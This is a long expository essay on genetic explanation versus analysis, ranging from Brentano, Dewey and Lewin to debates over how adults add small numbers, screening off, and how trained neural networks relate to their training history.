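# Explaining what a thing is by how it developed: genetic explanation in minds, organisms and trained AI systems

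## What it means to explain something by its development

A genetic explanation accounts for a thing by the stages of its development. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes. A historian who traces a law to the scandal that prompted it gives a genetic explanation, and so does a therapist who traces a fear of dogs to a childhood bite. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how far such an account explains what a thing is like now, and researchers who study trained AI systems have revived the argument.

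A scar on the forearm shows the difference between asking how a thing came about and asking what it is now and how it works. The scar came about because a kitchen knife slipped eleven years ago, the wound bled and clotted, and new tissue closed the gap over the following months. It is now a strip of dense collagen, the protein that gives skin its strength. The fibres lie mostly in one direction, so the strip stretches less than the skin around it, and it has no hair follicles or sweat glands, so it never sweats. Someone can answer either question without knowing the answer to the other, as when a doctor describes the tissue without knowing about the knife.

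The doctor's description is an analysis, which accounts for a present feature by describing the parts a system has now, what they do and how they are organised. The patient's story is a modest genetic explanation. Scholars who regularly explain things this way, tracing a mind, an organism or an institution from simpler precursors, follow the genetic method.

Woleński (2023), in *O wyjaśnianiu genetycznym* ("On Genetic Explanation"), describes a genetic explanation as a "genetic sequence" of events that ends with the fact to be explained. One of his examples is the fourteenth-century union of Poland and Lithuania, which historians explain by the threat from the Teutonic Knights. The logic is looser than in physics. An elliptical orbit can be deduced from the laws of mechanics and the starting conditions, but two threatened states might also have surrendered or fought separately. The philosopher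 of science Ernest Nagel counted genetic explanation as one of four kinds of scientific explanation, along with deductive, probabilistic and functional explanation. According to the National Academies' *Ernest Nagel*, he used "genetic" to mean the study of a phenomenon's historical roots. Woleński reports that Nagel addressed the looseness by treating the story as an argument with an unspoken general premise, which in this case would be that threatened states often unite. Since the premise is only that they often do, the sequence makes the union understandable without showing that it had to happen.

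### Cause, evidence and constitution

Saying that a thing's history explains one of its features can mean any of three things. The history may have caused the feature, as a knife cut on the arm can cause a stiff strip of skin. The history may also be evidence about the feature. A doctor who hears that the knife reached a tendon will expect the fingers to move less freely, even before testing them. Or the feature may consist partly in its history. Tissue is a scar only if it formed as a wound healed. If a laboratory could print an exact copy of the scarred arm, the copied strip would be just as stiff, but it would not be a scar.

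These claims are easy to confuse because they are often true together, but each can be true without the others. For example, the knife caused the stiffness. But once the doctor has stretched the skin and examined the fibres, learning that a knife made the cut, rather than a piece of broken glass, doesn't help predict how the skin will stretch, since either could have left the same tissue. Nor does the stiffness consist in having been cut, because the printed arm has it too.

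A past event can be evidence of a condition without having caused it. A long scar down the breastbone, for example, may come from a bypass operation, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. Anyone who learns of the operation has good reason to think that the patient has diseased arteries. But the operation did not cause the disease, and having had the operation is not part of what it means to have the disease.

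The age of the scar on the forearm is an example of constitution alone. Being eleven years old simply is having formed eleven years ago, so the date of the accident does not cause the scar's age in the way that the blade caused its stiffness. Nor is the date a clue to the age, though a doctor might use the scar's colour and texture as clues to the date.

An argument for one of these claims therefore does not establish the others, and much of the dispute over genetic explanation comes from people who prove one and then assert another.

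### Where the dispute arose

Franz Brentano, a philosopher who lectured in Vienna, introduced the terms used in this dispute. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he tried to give psychology an empirical foundation, and the only psychological laws he considered were about how mental phenomena follow one another. In manuscripts from 1875 onwards, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, he began to separate two kinds of psychology. Descriptive psychology sorts mental phenomena into types, analyses them into elements and works out which elements can exist without which others. Genetic psychology studies what causes mental phenomena and how they develop over time, which requires physiology.

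Brentano put description before causal explanation, and Seron gives an example in *Brentano's Project of Descriptive Psychology* that shows why. Someone looks at a rectangle that is half blue and half yellow and sees the halves contrast. A physiologist can explain the contrast by the different types of cone cell in the retina. But people know that blue contrasts with yellow from seeing the colours, not from inspecting a retina, and without that knowledge the physiologist would have nothing to explain. Brentano had a low opinion of researchers who looked for the causes of memory without a clear idea of what remembering is.

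Besides putting description first, he claimed it could be exact. Seron notes that by the lectures of 1887–8 he held that descriptive psychology is an exact science whose laws admit no exception, while genetic psychology would probably have to give up exactness for good. One such law was that every judgment is either positive or negative. Another was that green is composed of blue and yellow, but his confidence in that one looks misplaced, since many people who look at a pure green see neither colour in it. His argument for putting description first does not depend on these laws. It shows that an inquirer needs some description of a thing before asking for its causes, but not that the description must be complete by then, or that knowledge of the causes could never correct it.

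Meanwhile, Darwin's success had made the search for origins seem a model of good method, and scholars extended it from species to morals, institutions and knowledge. *Darwin and Evolutionary Ethics* records the debate at the time over whether conscience was a sense implanted once for all in human nature, or a gradual product that could be either analysed into simpler elements or traced back to social forces. Analysis and history were on the same side of that debate, since both rejected the idea of an unexplained intuition. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin went furthest, arguing in *The Influence of Darwin on Theory of Knowledge and Philosophy* that every method of reaching truths goes back, "when genetically considered", to basic processes of experimentation. Later, Howard (1919) could remark in passing in *John Dewey's Logical Theory* that "functionalism glories in the genetic method".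 Functionalists, Dewey among them, studied thinking by what it does for the organism.

John Dewey gave the genetic method its most careful defence in *The Evolutionary Method As Applied To Morality* (1902). His opponents were idealist philosophers who held that analysing what a moral fact is and tracing how it arose are distinct processes. The logician Gottlob Frege held a similar view, that an account of an idea's origin could never serve as its definition. Dewey replied that a chemist cannot understand water just by observing it, and finds the exact conditions under which it appears only by making some. He concluded that experiment is already a genetic method. Parental care and a child's lie can't be produced or dissected in a laboratory, so the study of morals has to use history in place of experiment. The early stages of a practice are crude and simple, which lets an inquirer pick out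 elements that later become too entangled to separate.

This is a claim about evidence, and Dewey was careful not to turn it into a claim about constitution. Water keeps all its properties after a chemist shows how to produce it. Similarly, he argued, if conscience developed out of the social instincts of animals, it does not follow that conscience is only animal instinct. Concluding from this origin alone that conscience has no authority would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether something is true or good by an origin that does not bear on the question. But water is a favorable example for his method, because it consists of the hydrogen and oxygen used to make it, so learning how to make it also reveals its composition. A scar does not contain the knife that caused it, and for anything more like a scar than like water, we still have to analyze the thing itself after learning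 how it was produced.

Four years before Dewey's paper, the experimental psychologist Edward Titchener had proposed a classification that included both kinds of inquiry. In *The Postulates of a Structural Psychology* (1898), he divided biology into morphology (the study of an organism's structure, or anatomy), physiology (the functions of its parts) and ontogeny (the individual's growth and decay, with embryology covering the earliest stage). He divided psychology in the same way into structural, functional and ontogenetic branches, the last covering childhood and adolescence. Each branch has a counterpart for the species or the group, making six psychologies in all.

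Titchener worked in the structural branch of psychology, whose task was to discover "what is there and in what quantity, not what it is there for". He kept genetic arguments out of this work. Psychologists disagreed over whether a red that someone sees and a red that someone calls to mind are one kind of mental element or two. Titchener thought the answer depended mainly on whether origin counted, since the eye arouses the seen red and the brain alone arouses the other. He said that analysis could settle the question if psychologists left origin out.

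The rule worked less well for the perception of space. Wilhelm Wundt's genetic theory held that spatial extent arises when elements without extent combine. Carl Stumpf held that every sensation has a certain bulk from the start. Titchener reported from his own experience that he could not conceive of a visual sensation that was not spread out. His report is good evidence about how visual sensations appear to an adult, but weak evidence against Wundt, because a sensation that now appears spread out and resists further analysis might still be the product of an earlier combination. Titchener conceded that one can hardly separate the problem of space from questions about the mind's development, and he ended his paper by saying that the study of function would not produce final results until the genetic and experimental methods could control it.

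His map also shows that "what is it now?" has more than one answer. Brentano had found mental acts such as judging, each directed at some object. Titchener classed these as functions and recognised only two kinds of structural element, sensations and simple feelings. Analysis, in the sense used for the scar, covers both the parts and what they do.

### Networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical structure that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture. The same architecture may translate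 French or produce gibberish, depending on its weights. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the input is a stretch of text in numerical form and the output is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

The weights start out random, as Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* explains, and training adjusts them automatically in a vast number of tiny steps while the model tries to predict the next word in passages from an enormous collection of text. The training objective is the quantity these steps are meant to improve, here the accuracy of the predictions. The usual way to choose the steps is gradient descent. A computer measures the error on some examples and works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight went up a little. To lower the error, it then subtracts that slope,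 multiplied by a small step size, from the weight. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random sample of the data for each step. Engineers can save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment during training.

For most machines, an account of how they were made includes an account of how they work. A programmer who writes a routine to sort names alphabetically has written the steps by which it sorts them. The makers of a language model choose the architecture, the data and the objective, and write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not write the mechanism by which the trained network translates a sentence or completes a proof. Gradient descent produces that mechanism, and someone who knows the whole training procedure may have no idea what the mechanism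 is.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, are divided between asking how a model works and asking why it works that way. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told Quanta Magazine that most of her colleagues ask how, usually by looking inside the model after training, while she asks why. Her colleagues might find a neuron that becomes active when the model is about to write French, and find that increasing its activity makes the model write more French. In her view, that still doesn't explain why the model works that way. She adapts her motto from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, by replacing evolution with stochastic gradient descent.

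Neither Titchener nor Dewey could inspect the parts of a mind directly or replay its development. The makers of a neural network can inspect every weight and save checkpoints from every stage of training, although Saphra complains that companies rarely let outsiders see these checkpoints. But a list of billions of weights is not an analysis of the network, just as a list of atoms is not an analysis of a forearm. Even with a log of every update, someone still has to work out which steps in training mattered.

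## What an analysis must supply that a history does not

A full record of how a neural network was trained can leave its mechanism unexplained. Similarly, a full record of how a door lock was made may not explain why it opens for one key and not others. The lock's history might be that a factory machine drilled five holes through a brass cylinder and its housing, and a worker then dropped two short pins and a spring into each hole. That record could be accurate and detailed but still omit how the lock works. The cylinder turns only when the gap between the two pins in every hole lines up with the cylinder's edge, and the right key lifts each pair of pins to that position.

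The general argument runs:

1. To analyse a capacity is to state which parts a system has now, what they do and how their organisation gives the system that capacity.
2. To give the system's history is to state which events produced those parts and put them in place.
3. A list of those events need not mention how the parts now work.
4. So someone can finish the history and still have the analysis to do.

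An engineer might work out how the lock operates from the factory's records, but the engineer would be doing the analysis, with the records as evidence. A harder objection is that a complete history runs up to the present, so its last entry would list the parts as they are now. That entry would contain the facts an analyst needs, but a list of ten pins is not an analysis, just as a list of the atoms in a forearm is not. Someone still has to notice that the pins' lengths matter because they determine where the gaps fall, and that the colour of the brass doesn't matter.

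The argument leaves open whether the past has anything to add once someone has the analysis, which is a separate question.

### Frege on numbers and their origins

Frege gave the best-known warning against confusing analysis with history. He held that an account of an idea's origin can't define it. According to Klement's *Gottlob Frege* (2010), he wrote *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) to explain in ordinary language the core of his attempt to derive arithmetic from logic. In the introduction, he mocked writers who answer the question of what a number is by describing how children or prehistoric people first counted pebbles. He also warned that an account of how someone becomes aware of a truth is not a proof of it, since otherwise a proof of Pythagoras's theorem might have to mention the phosphorus in the brain.

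Frege thought it perfectly legitimate to ask how things began and to try to learn their nature from that, but he thought the method had limits. He held that what people call the history of a concept is really a history of our knowledge of the concept, or of the meanings of words. For example, European mathematicians resisted negative numbers for centuries. On Frege's view, their eventual acceptance of them was a change in mathematicians' understanding, not in the numbers.

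A waiter can make sure that a table has as many knives as plates by laying one knife beside each plate, without counting either. Frege took this pairing-off to be what it is for two collections to have the same number, and he defined the number three, roughly, as the class of all collections that pair off with a given trio. This definition does not depend on how anyone learns to count. Frege's project still failed, because it relied on a theory of classes, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that Frege's axioms for classes lead to a contradiction. Russell found the fault by logic, and watching children learn to count would not have exposed it.

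Frege's warning applies only partly to minds. He thought that numbers do not change, whereas the mechanism by which a person adds begins in early childhood and changes with practice. He would also have dismissed an analysis of that mechanism, like its history, as irrelevant to what numbers are.

### Explaining a change and explaining a capacity

In *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983), the philosopher Robert Cummins drew a distinction that does apply to mechanisms, between transition theories, which explain a change in a system by its causes, and property theories, which explain what it is about a system that gives it a certain property. A pan of water may get hotter because someone lit the gas under it. But being hot consists in the water's molecules moving with more energy on average, and lighting the gas is no part of that. A history is a chain of changes like this heating,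 and extending it further back only explains more of them.

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Cummins had already described how to explain a capacity. The analyst breaks it down into simpler capacities that, exercised in the right order, amount to exercising the original capacity. His example was an assembly line, where each worker does one simple task and the tasks, done in order, build the product, even if no worker could build it alone.

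The same capacity can be broken down in several ways, though, and a plausible breakdown may describe a process that the system doesn't use. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver distinguished etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive explanations, which show how the activities of a mechanism's parts together make up what the whole does. By his test, changing a genuine part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change the part. A nerve cell's sodium channels pass this test because blocking them with tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops the cell from firing, and making the cell fire opens them. If a model could produce the behaviour but nobody has shown that it matches the real parts, Craver calls it only a "how-possibly" model.

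One way biologists separate these questions is to distinguish proximate from ultimate causes. In "Cause and Effect in Biology" (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began to fly south on the night of 25 August. In his account, the proximate causes were the bird's response to shortening days and a cold front that had just come through. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that natural selection has given them an inherited disposition to leave. A physiologist could fully explain how the bird responds to day length without explaining why warblers evolved that response while owls in the same wood stay for the winter.

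Mayr's division is not the same as the one between analysis and history. A cold front and the events of the warbler's growth from an egg are both proximate causes, but neither belongs in an account of how the parts of an adult warbler work. Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, made a finer division in "On Aims and Methods of Ethology" (1963). For any behaviour, he asked what causes it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved and how it helps the animal survive. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a red spot on the parent's bill. A biologist can ask which features of the bill set off the pecking, how the chick's aim improves over its first days, what ancestral behaviour the pecking came from, and whether it gets the chick fed. The questions about development and evolution both require histories, over very different stretches of time. An analysis of the chick answers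 only part of the question about causes, because the parent's bill is also a cause.

### How adults add small numbers

Children begin to add by counting, and psychologists disagree about what the same people are doing fifteen years later.

Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, insisted on separating tasks, meaning what a child has to do, from processes, meaning what goes on inside the child. In one experiment he described, teachers taught a group of fourth-graders the laws of arithmetic, such as 2 × 3 = 3 × 2. The children then had to fill in the blanks in equations like 2 × 3 = 3 × __. From differences in their errors and rates of learning, the experimenters inferred that on problems with one blank, most of the children looked for a number on the left that was missing from the right and wrote it down, without using the laws. An accurate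 history of the lessons would have suggested that they were using the laws.

In 1972 Groen and Parkman timed first-graders who answered sums no larger than 5 + 4 by pressing numbered buttons. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that the best predictor of a child's time was the smaller of the two numbers. Each extra unit in it added about 410 milliseconds, so 4 + 3 took roughly 0.4 seconds longer than 4 + 2. A child who starts from the larger number and counts up would produce this pattern. The exceptions were ties such as 3 + 3, which were quick whatever their size, and Groen and Parkman concluded that children remember those.

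For adults the slope was only 20 milliseconds per unit, which Groen and Parkman thought too fast for counting. They proposed that adults usually remember the answer and count only when memory fails, in about 5% of trials. This assumes that adults count as slowly as six-year-olds, since 410 milliseconds per unit in one trial out of twenty averages 20.5. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, cite an estimate of about 125 milliseconds per step for counting. At that speed, adults would have to count in about 16% of trials to produce the same slope.

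Later versions of the memory account explain the slope without assuming that adults count. In Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model, every answer a child gives, right or wrong, strengthens the link in memory between the problem and that answer. Larger sums take more counting steps, so children make more mistakes on them, and the wrong answers later compete with the right one. On this account, childhood counting is part of why adults answer larger sums more slowly.

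Barrouillet and Thevenot challenged the whole approach with data from 91 students, who each solved every sum of two numbers from 1 to 4 six times. Psychologists had generally assumed that adults know these sums by heart. For sums of two different numbers, times rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total, and the correlation between time and total was 0.89. Students took 709 milliseconds to solve 4 + 1 and 687 to solve 3 + 1, though it is hard to see why 4 + 1 should be harder to remember. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that most adults still count through the number sequence, too fast to notice. Only 15 of the students showed no effect of size on their times. They were also the fastest on average, which suggests that remembering the answers saves time.

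Two accounts of how adults do simple sums start from the same history. Children count, practise the same sums thousands of times and get faster. On one account practice fills a store of remembered answers, and on the other it speeds up the counting until it no longer feels like counting. Adults' reports can't settle which is right, because on the second account people mistake fast counting for remembering. In Craver's terms these are two how-possibly models, and researchers have had to look for measurements that would distinguish them.

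Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, reasoned that very fast counting might work only for numbers up to four, because people can hold about four items in the focus of attention at once. They tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and concentrated on 51 who reported remembering nearly all the small ones. When both numbers were four or less, leaving out ties, these people took 46 milliseconds longer for each unit of the total. For totals from 7 to 10 with at least one number above four, leaving out sums that add 1, the slope was −5 milliseconds, which was not reliably different from zero.

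Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, found several problems with this. If adults count out the total, 2 + 3 should take as long as 1 + 4, but the 51 adults took 48 milliseconds longer on 2 + 3. In Campbell's earlier computer model of memory, similar problems compete and larger answers are harder to tell apart. The model involves no counting, yet its predicted times for the smallest sums had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual times. Chen and Campbell also argued that children usually move from counting out both numbers to counting up from the larger one, so it would be odd if the older, clumsier method became automatic. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but practice need not preserve the method a child usually uses.

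The best evidence that adults remember small sums, rather than work them out by a procedure, comes from changing how much practice they get, which is close to the kind of intervention Craver asks for. Practising a procedure should speed up every problem that uses it, but adults who practise some sums, such as 4 + 3, get no faster at similar sums they haven't practised, such as 3 + 2. Practice does transfer when people add zero, which they seem to do by a rule, and when they count through the alphabet to solve problems like B + 5 = G. Small sums are not already too fast to improve, because even sums that add 1 get quicker when people repeat them.

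In reply, Thevenot and Barrouillet's *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* (2020) returned to the flat slope for additions that include a number above four, where Campbell's model predicts that solution times should also rise. Chen and Campbell had argued that people know pairs that make 10 especially well, and that sums to 9 might benefit from being next to them. But the slope stays flat, at 1 millisecond, when sums to 10 are excluded, and sums to 11 get no such benefit from being next to sums to 10. The exemption for 9 looks improvised, and the flat slope remains a difficulty for the memory account.

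Response times alone may not be enough. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues scanned the brains of 128 people aged from 8 to adulthood, and first looked for regions that became more active as sums got larger in the 8- and 9-year-olds, many of whom still count openly. In one such region, part of a groove in the parietal lobe called the intraparietal sulcus, the response to size grew stronger with age, but only when both numbers were four or less. The fast-counting account predicts this boundary at four. The involvement of the same region in children and adults is weaker evidence, since that region could support more than one way of handling numbers. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 first- and sixth-graders and favored the memory account. The older children still took longer over larger sums of two different numbers, and the results did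 not fit a special mechanism for numbers up to four.

The dispute is still open, though the practice experiments slightly favour memory. Comparisons across ages don't settle it through history alone, because a developmental account of addition needs an analysis for each age and so can't replace analysis. Andras and Macizo learned about sixth-graders by timing sixth-graders, and the brain scans recorded what each person's brain was doing that day.

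### Two challenges to the separation

Alfred North Whitehead denied that a thing's history is separate from an analysis of what it is. In *Process and Reality* (1929), he held that "how an actual entity becomes constitutes what that actual entity is". On his view, giving a thing's history does more than identify the events that produced it, because the thing is its process of becoming.

Whitehead's principle applies only to actual entities, the momentary events of experience that make up everything else in his system. Each takes in the ones before it, becomes complete and perishes. A stone or a person is a long succession of them, which he called a society. He also held that the phases of an actual entity's becoming do not follow one another in physical time. This becoming is therefore not a history like a childhood, and the principle doesn't imply that an adult's way of adding consists partly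 in having once counted on fingers.

A follower of Whitehead could answer that societies last only because each member inherits its character from earlier ones, so a lasting thing is also a process. Someone who separates genesis from analysis can accept this, because an analysis may describe a process. Counting from three to five is a process, and on the fast-counting account an adult finishes it in well under a second. The years in primary school are not part of that process. Some features include their history by definition, as being a scar does, but the capacity to add does not, because a person who acquired the same mechanism in some other way could add just as well.

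Kevin Laland and colleagues raised a different problem in "Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited" (2011). They objected that Mayr's division encourages biologists to treat development as something evolution explains and to overlook it as a cause of evolution. In their view, causation is reciprocal, because natural selection shapes how organisms develop and behave, and what organisms do as they develop changes the selection that they and their descendants face. Where people kept dairy cattle, for example, adults who could digest milk tended to leave more children, so the ability spread, and populations that could live on milk had more reason to keep cattle.

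Reciprocal causation challenges the premise that a list of producing events need not mention how the parts work. If the activities of earlier organisms helped to produce the traits of later ones, a full history has to include how the earlier organisms worked. Addition involves a similar loop on a smaller scale. In Siegler and Shrager's model, each sum a child counts out changes the memory the child will use next time. A defender of the premise should concede this and point out that the premise is about how the parts work now. The history of a milk-drinking population includes how its ancestors digested milk, but a physiologist has to examine someone alive today to find out how that person digests it.

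Laland and colleagues show that how a system operates can be among the causes of its later form, but how it operates and how it arose are still separate questions. Their point matters in practice because, when a system shapes its own development, knowing how its earlier stages worked gives an inquirer a sensible first guess about how it works today. For adult addition that guess would be counting, and the practice experiments suggest that it is wrong.

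## Whether the present state makes the past irrelevant

The strongest case against explaining behaviour by its history starts from the idea that the past affects behaviour only through what it has left in the present. Suppose psychologists settled the dispute about addition and knew exactly how one adult works out 4 + 3. They could predict her answer and roughly how long she would take. It is hard to see what her old school reports could add, because her lessons affected her by changing her brain, and the psychologists would already know about those changes.

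### Lewin's principle of contemporaneity

In *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936), Kurt Lewin distinguished two questions that people ask with the word "why". He imagined sitting under a tree in the rain and asking why he wasn't getting wet. One answer uses the laws of mechanics to calculate, from the speed and direction of the drops and the positions of the leaves and the man, that the drops will miss him. Another answer is that his grandfather planted the tree and nursed it through its early years in poor soil, and that last year the state dropped a plan for a road that would have meant cutting it down. Lewin called the first answer systematic and the second historical. He thought both were legitimate and that neither could replace the other.

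Lewin complained that psychologists kept giving historical answers to systematic questions. For example, some explained why people everywhere express an emotion in the same way by saying that the expression had once been useful to their ancestors. He wanted them to look at what the situations that now bring out the expression have in common.

He opposed this habit with the principle of contemporaneity, which holds that only the present situation can influence present events. He wrote it as B = f(PE), meaning that behaviour (B) depends on the person (P) and the environment (E) as they are at the time. He argued that only "what is concrete can have effects", and since the past no longer exists, it can't have effects now.

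That argument is too quick, because a cause can be gone before its effect occurs. A star that exploded a thousand years ago can cause a flash that an astronomer sees tonight. Lewin needs the claim that past events affect the present only through something that exists now. The explosion affects the astronomer only through the light now entering her telescope, and the same light from another source would look the same to her. Lewin's own wording allows for this, since he said that a person's history has a decisive but indirect influence on the present.

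In a 1943 essay that appears in *Field Theory in Social Science*, he restated the principle in the language of physics. The rate at which some quantity x changes at time t depends on the situation S at that time:

dx/dt = F(Sᵗ)

Physicists can sometimes calculate a present change from a past situation. An astronomer who knows the relevant physical laws can work out how fast Mars is moving tonight from the planets' positions and velocities a year ago, provided nothing from outside has disturbed the solar system since. But she could also work it out from their positions and velocities a year from now, and nobody concludes that next year's positions are acting on Mars tonight. So being able to calculate the present from the past doesn't show that the past acts directly on the present.

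Dorwin Cartwright, who edited the book, wrote in the foreword that this principle caused more controversy than any other part of Lewin's system. Lewin did not intend it as an attack on psychoanalysis, with its emphasis on early childhood, or as a denial that people learn, though many readers took it in one of these ways. He counted habits as part of the present situation, along with a person's current view of the past and future. He also discussed when a psychologist should infer someone's present state from their history and when to test it directly.

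Plans fit the principle as habits do. In Stendhal's novel *The Red and the Black*, the young tutor Julien has resolved to touch the hand of his employer's wife, and one evening he gives himself until the clock strikes ten. The wait is agony for him. The future touch can't cause his agony, since he might lose his nerve and never do it. Lewin said the cause is the intention, which Julien has as he waits. Similarly, someone can feel embarrassed today by a remark they wrongly remember making.

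The "present" in this principle can't be an instant, though. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so a description of the situation has to include the direction and speed of any changes, which take time to measure. Lewin gave the example of someone in the middle of saying "a". An observer has to listen longer to learn that the word is "can", and longer still to learn that the sentence is a politician's attempt to back away from a position. The ball is consistent with the principle because its speed is a fact about the present, even if an observer needs a moment to measure it. The politician is a harder case because a sentence counts as backing away only because of what the speaker said earlier. The past therefore helps determine what the behaviour is, even if it isn't needed to predict the next words.

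Bertrand Russell thought the principle might be false. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he noted that nobody had found the trace that an experience supposedly leaves in the brain. He suggested that the past experience might itself be part of the direct cause of remembering, with no lasting trace to connect the two, and he called this "mnemic causation".

Neuroscientists can now alter such traces. In "Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus" (2013), Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues labelled the cells in the hippocampus that were active while mice explored a box, so that light would switch those cells on again. They then put the mice in a second box and gave them electric shocks while shining the light. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although nothing bad had happened to them there. Their fear matched their altered brains rather than their history in that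 box. One experiment on mice can't prove that the past never acts directly, but the result is what we would expect if memories work through present traces, and Russell's alternative has no comparable evidence.

### The formula for screening off

Philosophers of science have a more general way to state the principle. A present state screens off the past when

P(B | S, H) = P(B | S)

Here B is a behaviour, S is the present state of the system and its surroundings, and H is the history that led to that state. P(B | S) is the probability of the behaviour given the state, and P(B | S, H) is its probability given both the state and the history. The equation means that if someone knows the state, learning the history won't change the probability they should give to the behaviour. Unlike Lewin's version, this one allows for chance. A state might make a behaviour only 70% likely, as long as that probability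 is the same whatever history led to the state.

The equation is weaker than the claim that the past is irrelevant. In a row of ten dominoes, a push on the first causes the last to fall. Once we know that the ninth is toppling towards the tenth, learning of the push doesn't help us predict what the tenth will do, but the push is still one of the causes of its fall. If we can't see any domino after the first, the push is the best evidence we have. Screening off therefore means only that a history stops being useful evidence about behaviour once the state is known. The history can still be a cause of the behaviour, and screening off doesn't cover features that consist partly in their history.

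### Chess and a heater

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure used chess to argue that the present state of a language is independent of its past. In *Course in General Linguistics*, published posthumously in 1916, he said that a chess position doesn't depend on the moves that led to it. Someone who has watched the whole game can describe the position no better than someone who has just walked in. Similarly, English speakers use "feet" as the plural of "foot" without knowing that the vowel changed because of an ending the word has since lost. Swiggers (2014), in *La langue mise en échec(s)*, counts three places where the *Course* uses the comparison. Saussure admitted that the comparison has one weakness, since chess players intend their moves but nobody plans the changes in a language.

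Another weakness is that some rules of chess depend on earlier moves. A player may castle, moving the king and a rook in a single turn, only if neither piece has moved. If a pawn advances two squares and passes an enemy pawn that could have captured it after a one-square advance, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had moved only one. FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2026), the rules of the international chess federation, allow this capture, called *en passant*, only on the very next move. A player can also claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time. Two boards can therefore look identical although White may castle on one and not on the other, and the person who has just walked in can't tell which is which.

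Including a record of the relevant moves in the position can repair the comparison. The notation that chess programs use to store a position records whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available and whether an *en passant* capture is possible, as well as where the pieces are. It leaves out earlier positions, so a program needs a separate list of them to detect repetitions. The record can still be much shorter than the game. For castling, for example, it matters whether the king has moved, but not when.

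A heater is a simpler example of the same thing. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. The gap stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. The heater is on at 18 degrees and off at 22, but at 20 it could be either.

Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the room takes 20 minutes to warm between those temperatures and 40 minutes to cool, at steady rates. The room then spends twice as long near 20 degrees while cooling as while warming, so someone who checks the thermometer at a random moment and reads 20 should think there is a one in three chance that the heater is on. Learning that the room was at 19 more recently than at 21 would raise that probability to 1, and learning the reverse would lower it to 0. So the temperature alone doesn't make the past irrelevant to whether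 the heater is on.

The thermostat has a relay, a switch that stays closed after the room gets too cold and stays open after it gets too warm. If we count the relay's position as part of the present state, the earlier temperatures add nothing. Someone who knows that the room is at 20 degrees and the relay is closed already knows that the heater is on. In ordinary use this is hard to confirm, because a closed relay and a recent cold spell always go together. But a repairer can close the relay by hand in a room that has just cooled from 21 degrees, and the heater comes on.

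People can behave like the heater. At the same blood alcohol level, drinkers tend to feel drunker while the level is rising than while it is falling. Someone who knows only the level can better predict how drunk a person feels by asking when they started drinking. The usual explanation is that the brain begins to adapt during the same evening. If so, a description that included those adaptations would make the timing redundant, just as a description that includes the relay does for the heater.

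So screening off holds for a full description of the state and often fails for a coarse one. *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (2013) argues more generally that an incomplete list of causes may fail to screen off one event from another. If history improves a prediction, the description of the present is probably incomplete. Psychologists nearly always work with coarse descriptions, such as questionnaire scores, so they have good reason to ask about the past even if Lewin was right.

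If every failure of screening off is taken to show that the description was incomplete, no evidence could count against the principle. To avoid this, we should require people to find the missing part and test it, as the repairer does with the relay and as Ramirez and colleagues did with the labelled cells. Where nobody has found the missing part, the principle is an expectation based on its success elsewhere. The same caution applies to the psychologist Gordon Allport's claim of functional autonomy, that adult motives can become independent of the motives they grew from.

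### When the route matters and when it doesn't

Screening off is about what a system in a given state will do next. How it got into that state is a different question, which sometimes takes very little history to answer. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been sitting in an office for hours. It makes no difference whether the coffee was scalding or warm when someone put it down.

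Sober (1983) named this kind of explanation in *Equilibrium Explanation* and argued that it is not causal. His main example was the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why there are about as many men as women. If 400 males and 600 females have 1,200 children between them, the males average three children each and the females two, because every child has one father and one mother. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren than average. If their children inherit this tendency, it will spread, and males will become more common. The advantage shrinks as the numbers get closer to equal, and it reverses if males become the majority. According to *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, Fisher's own version was more general, because the balance is between the total resources parents put into sons and into daughters.

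Fisher's account doesn't mention what the sex ratio was in 1000 or 1500. For Sober, a causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present state. Fisher instead showed that the population would have reached equal numbers of males and females by any of a wide range of routes.

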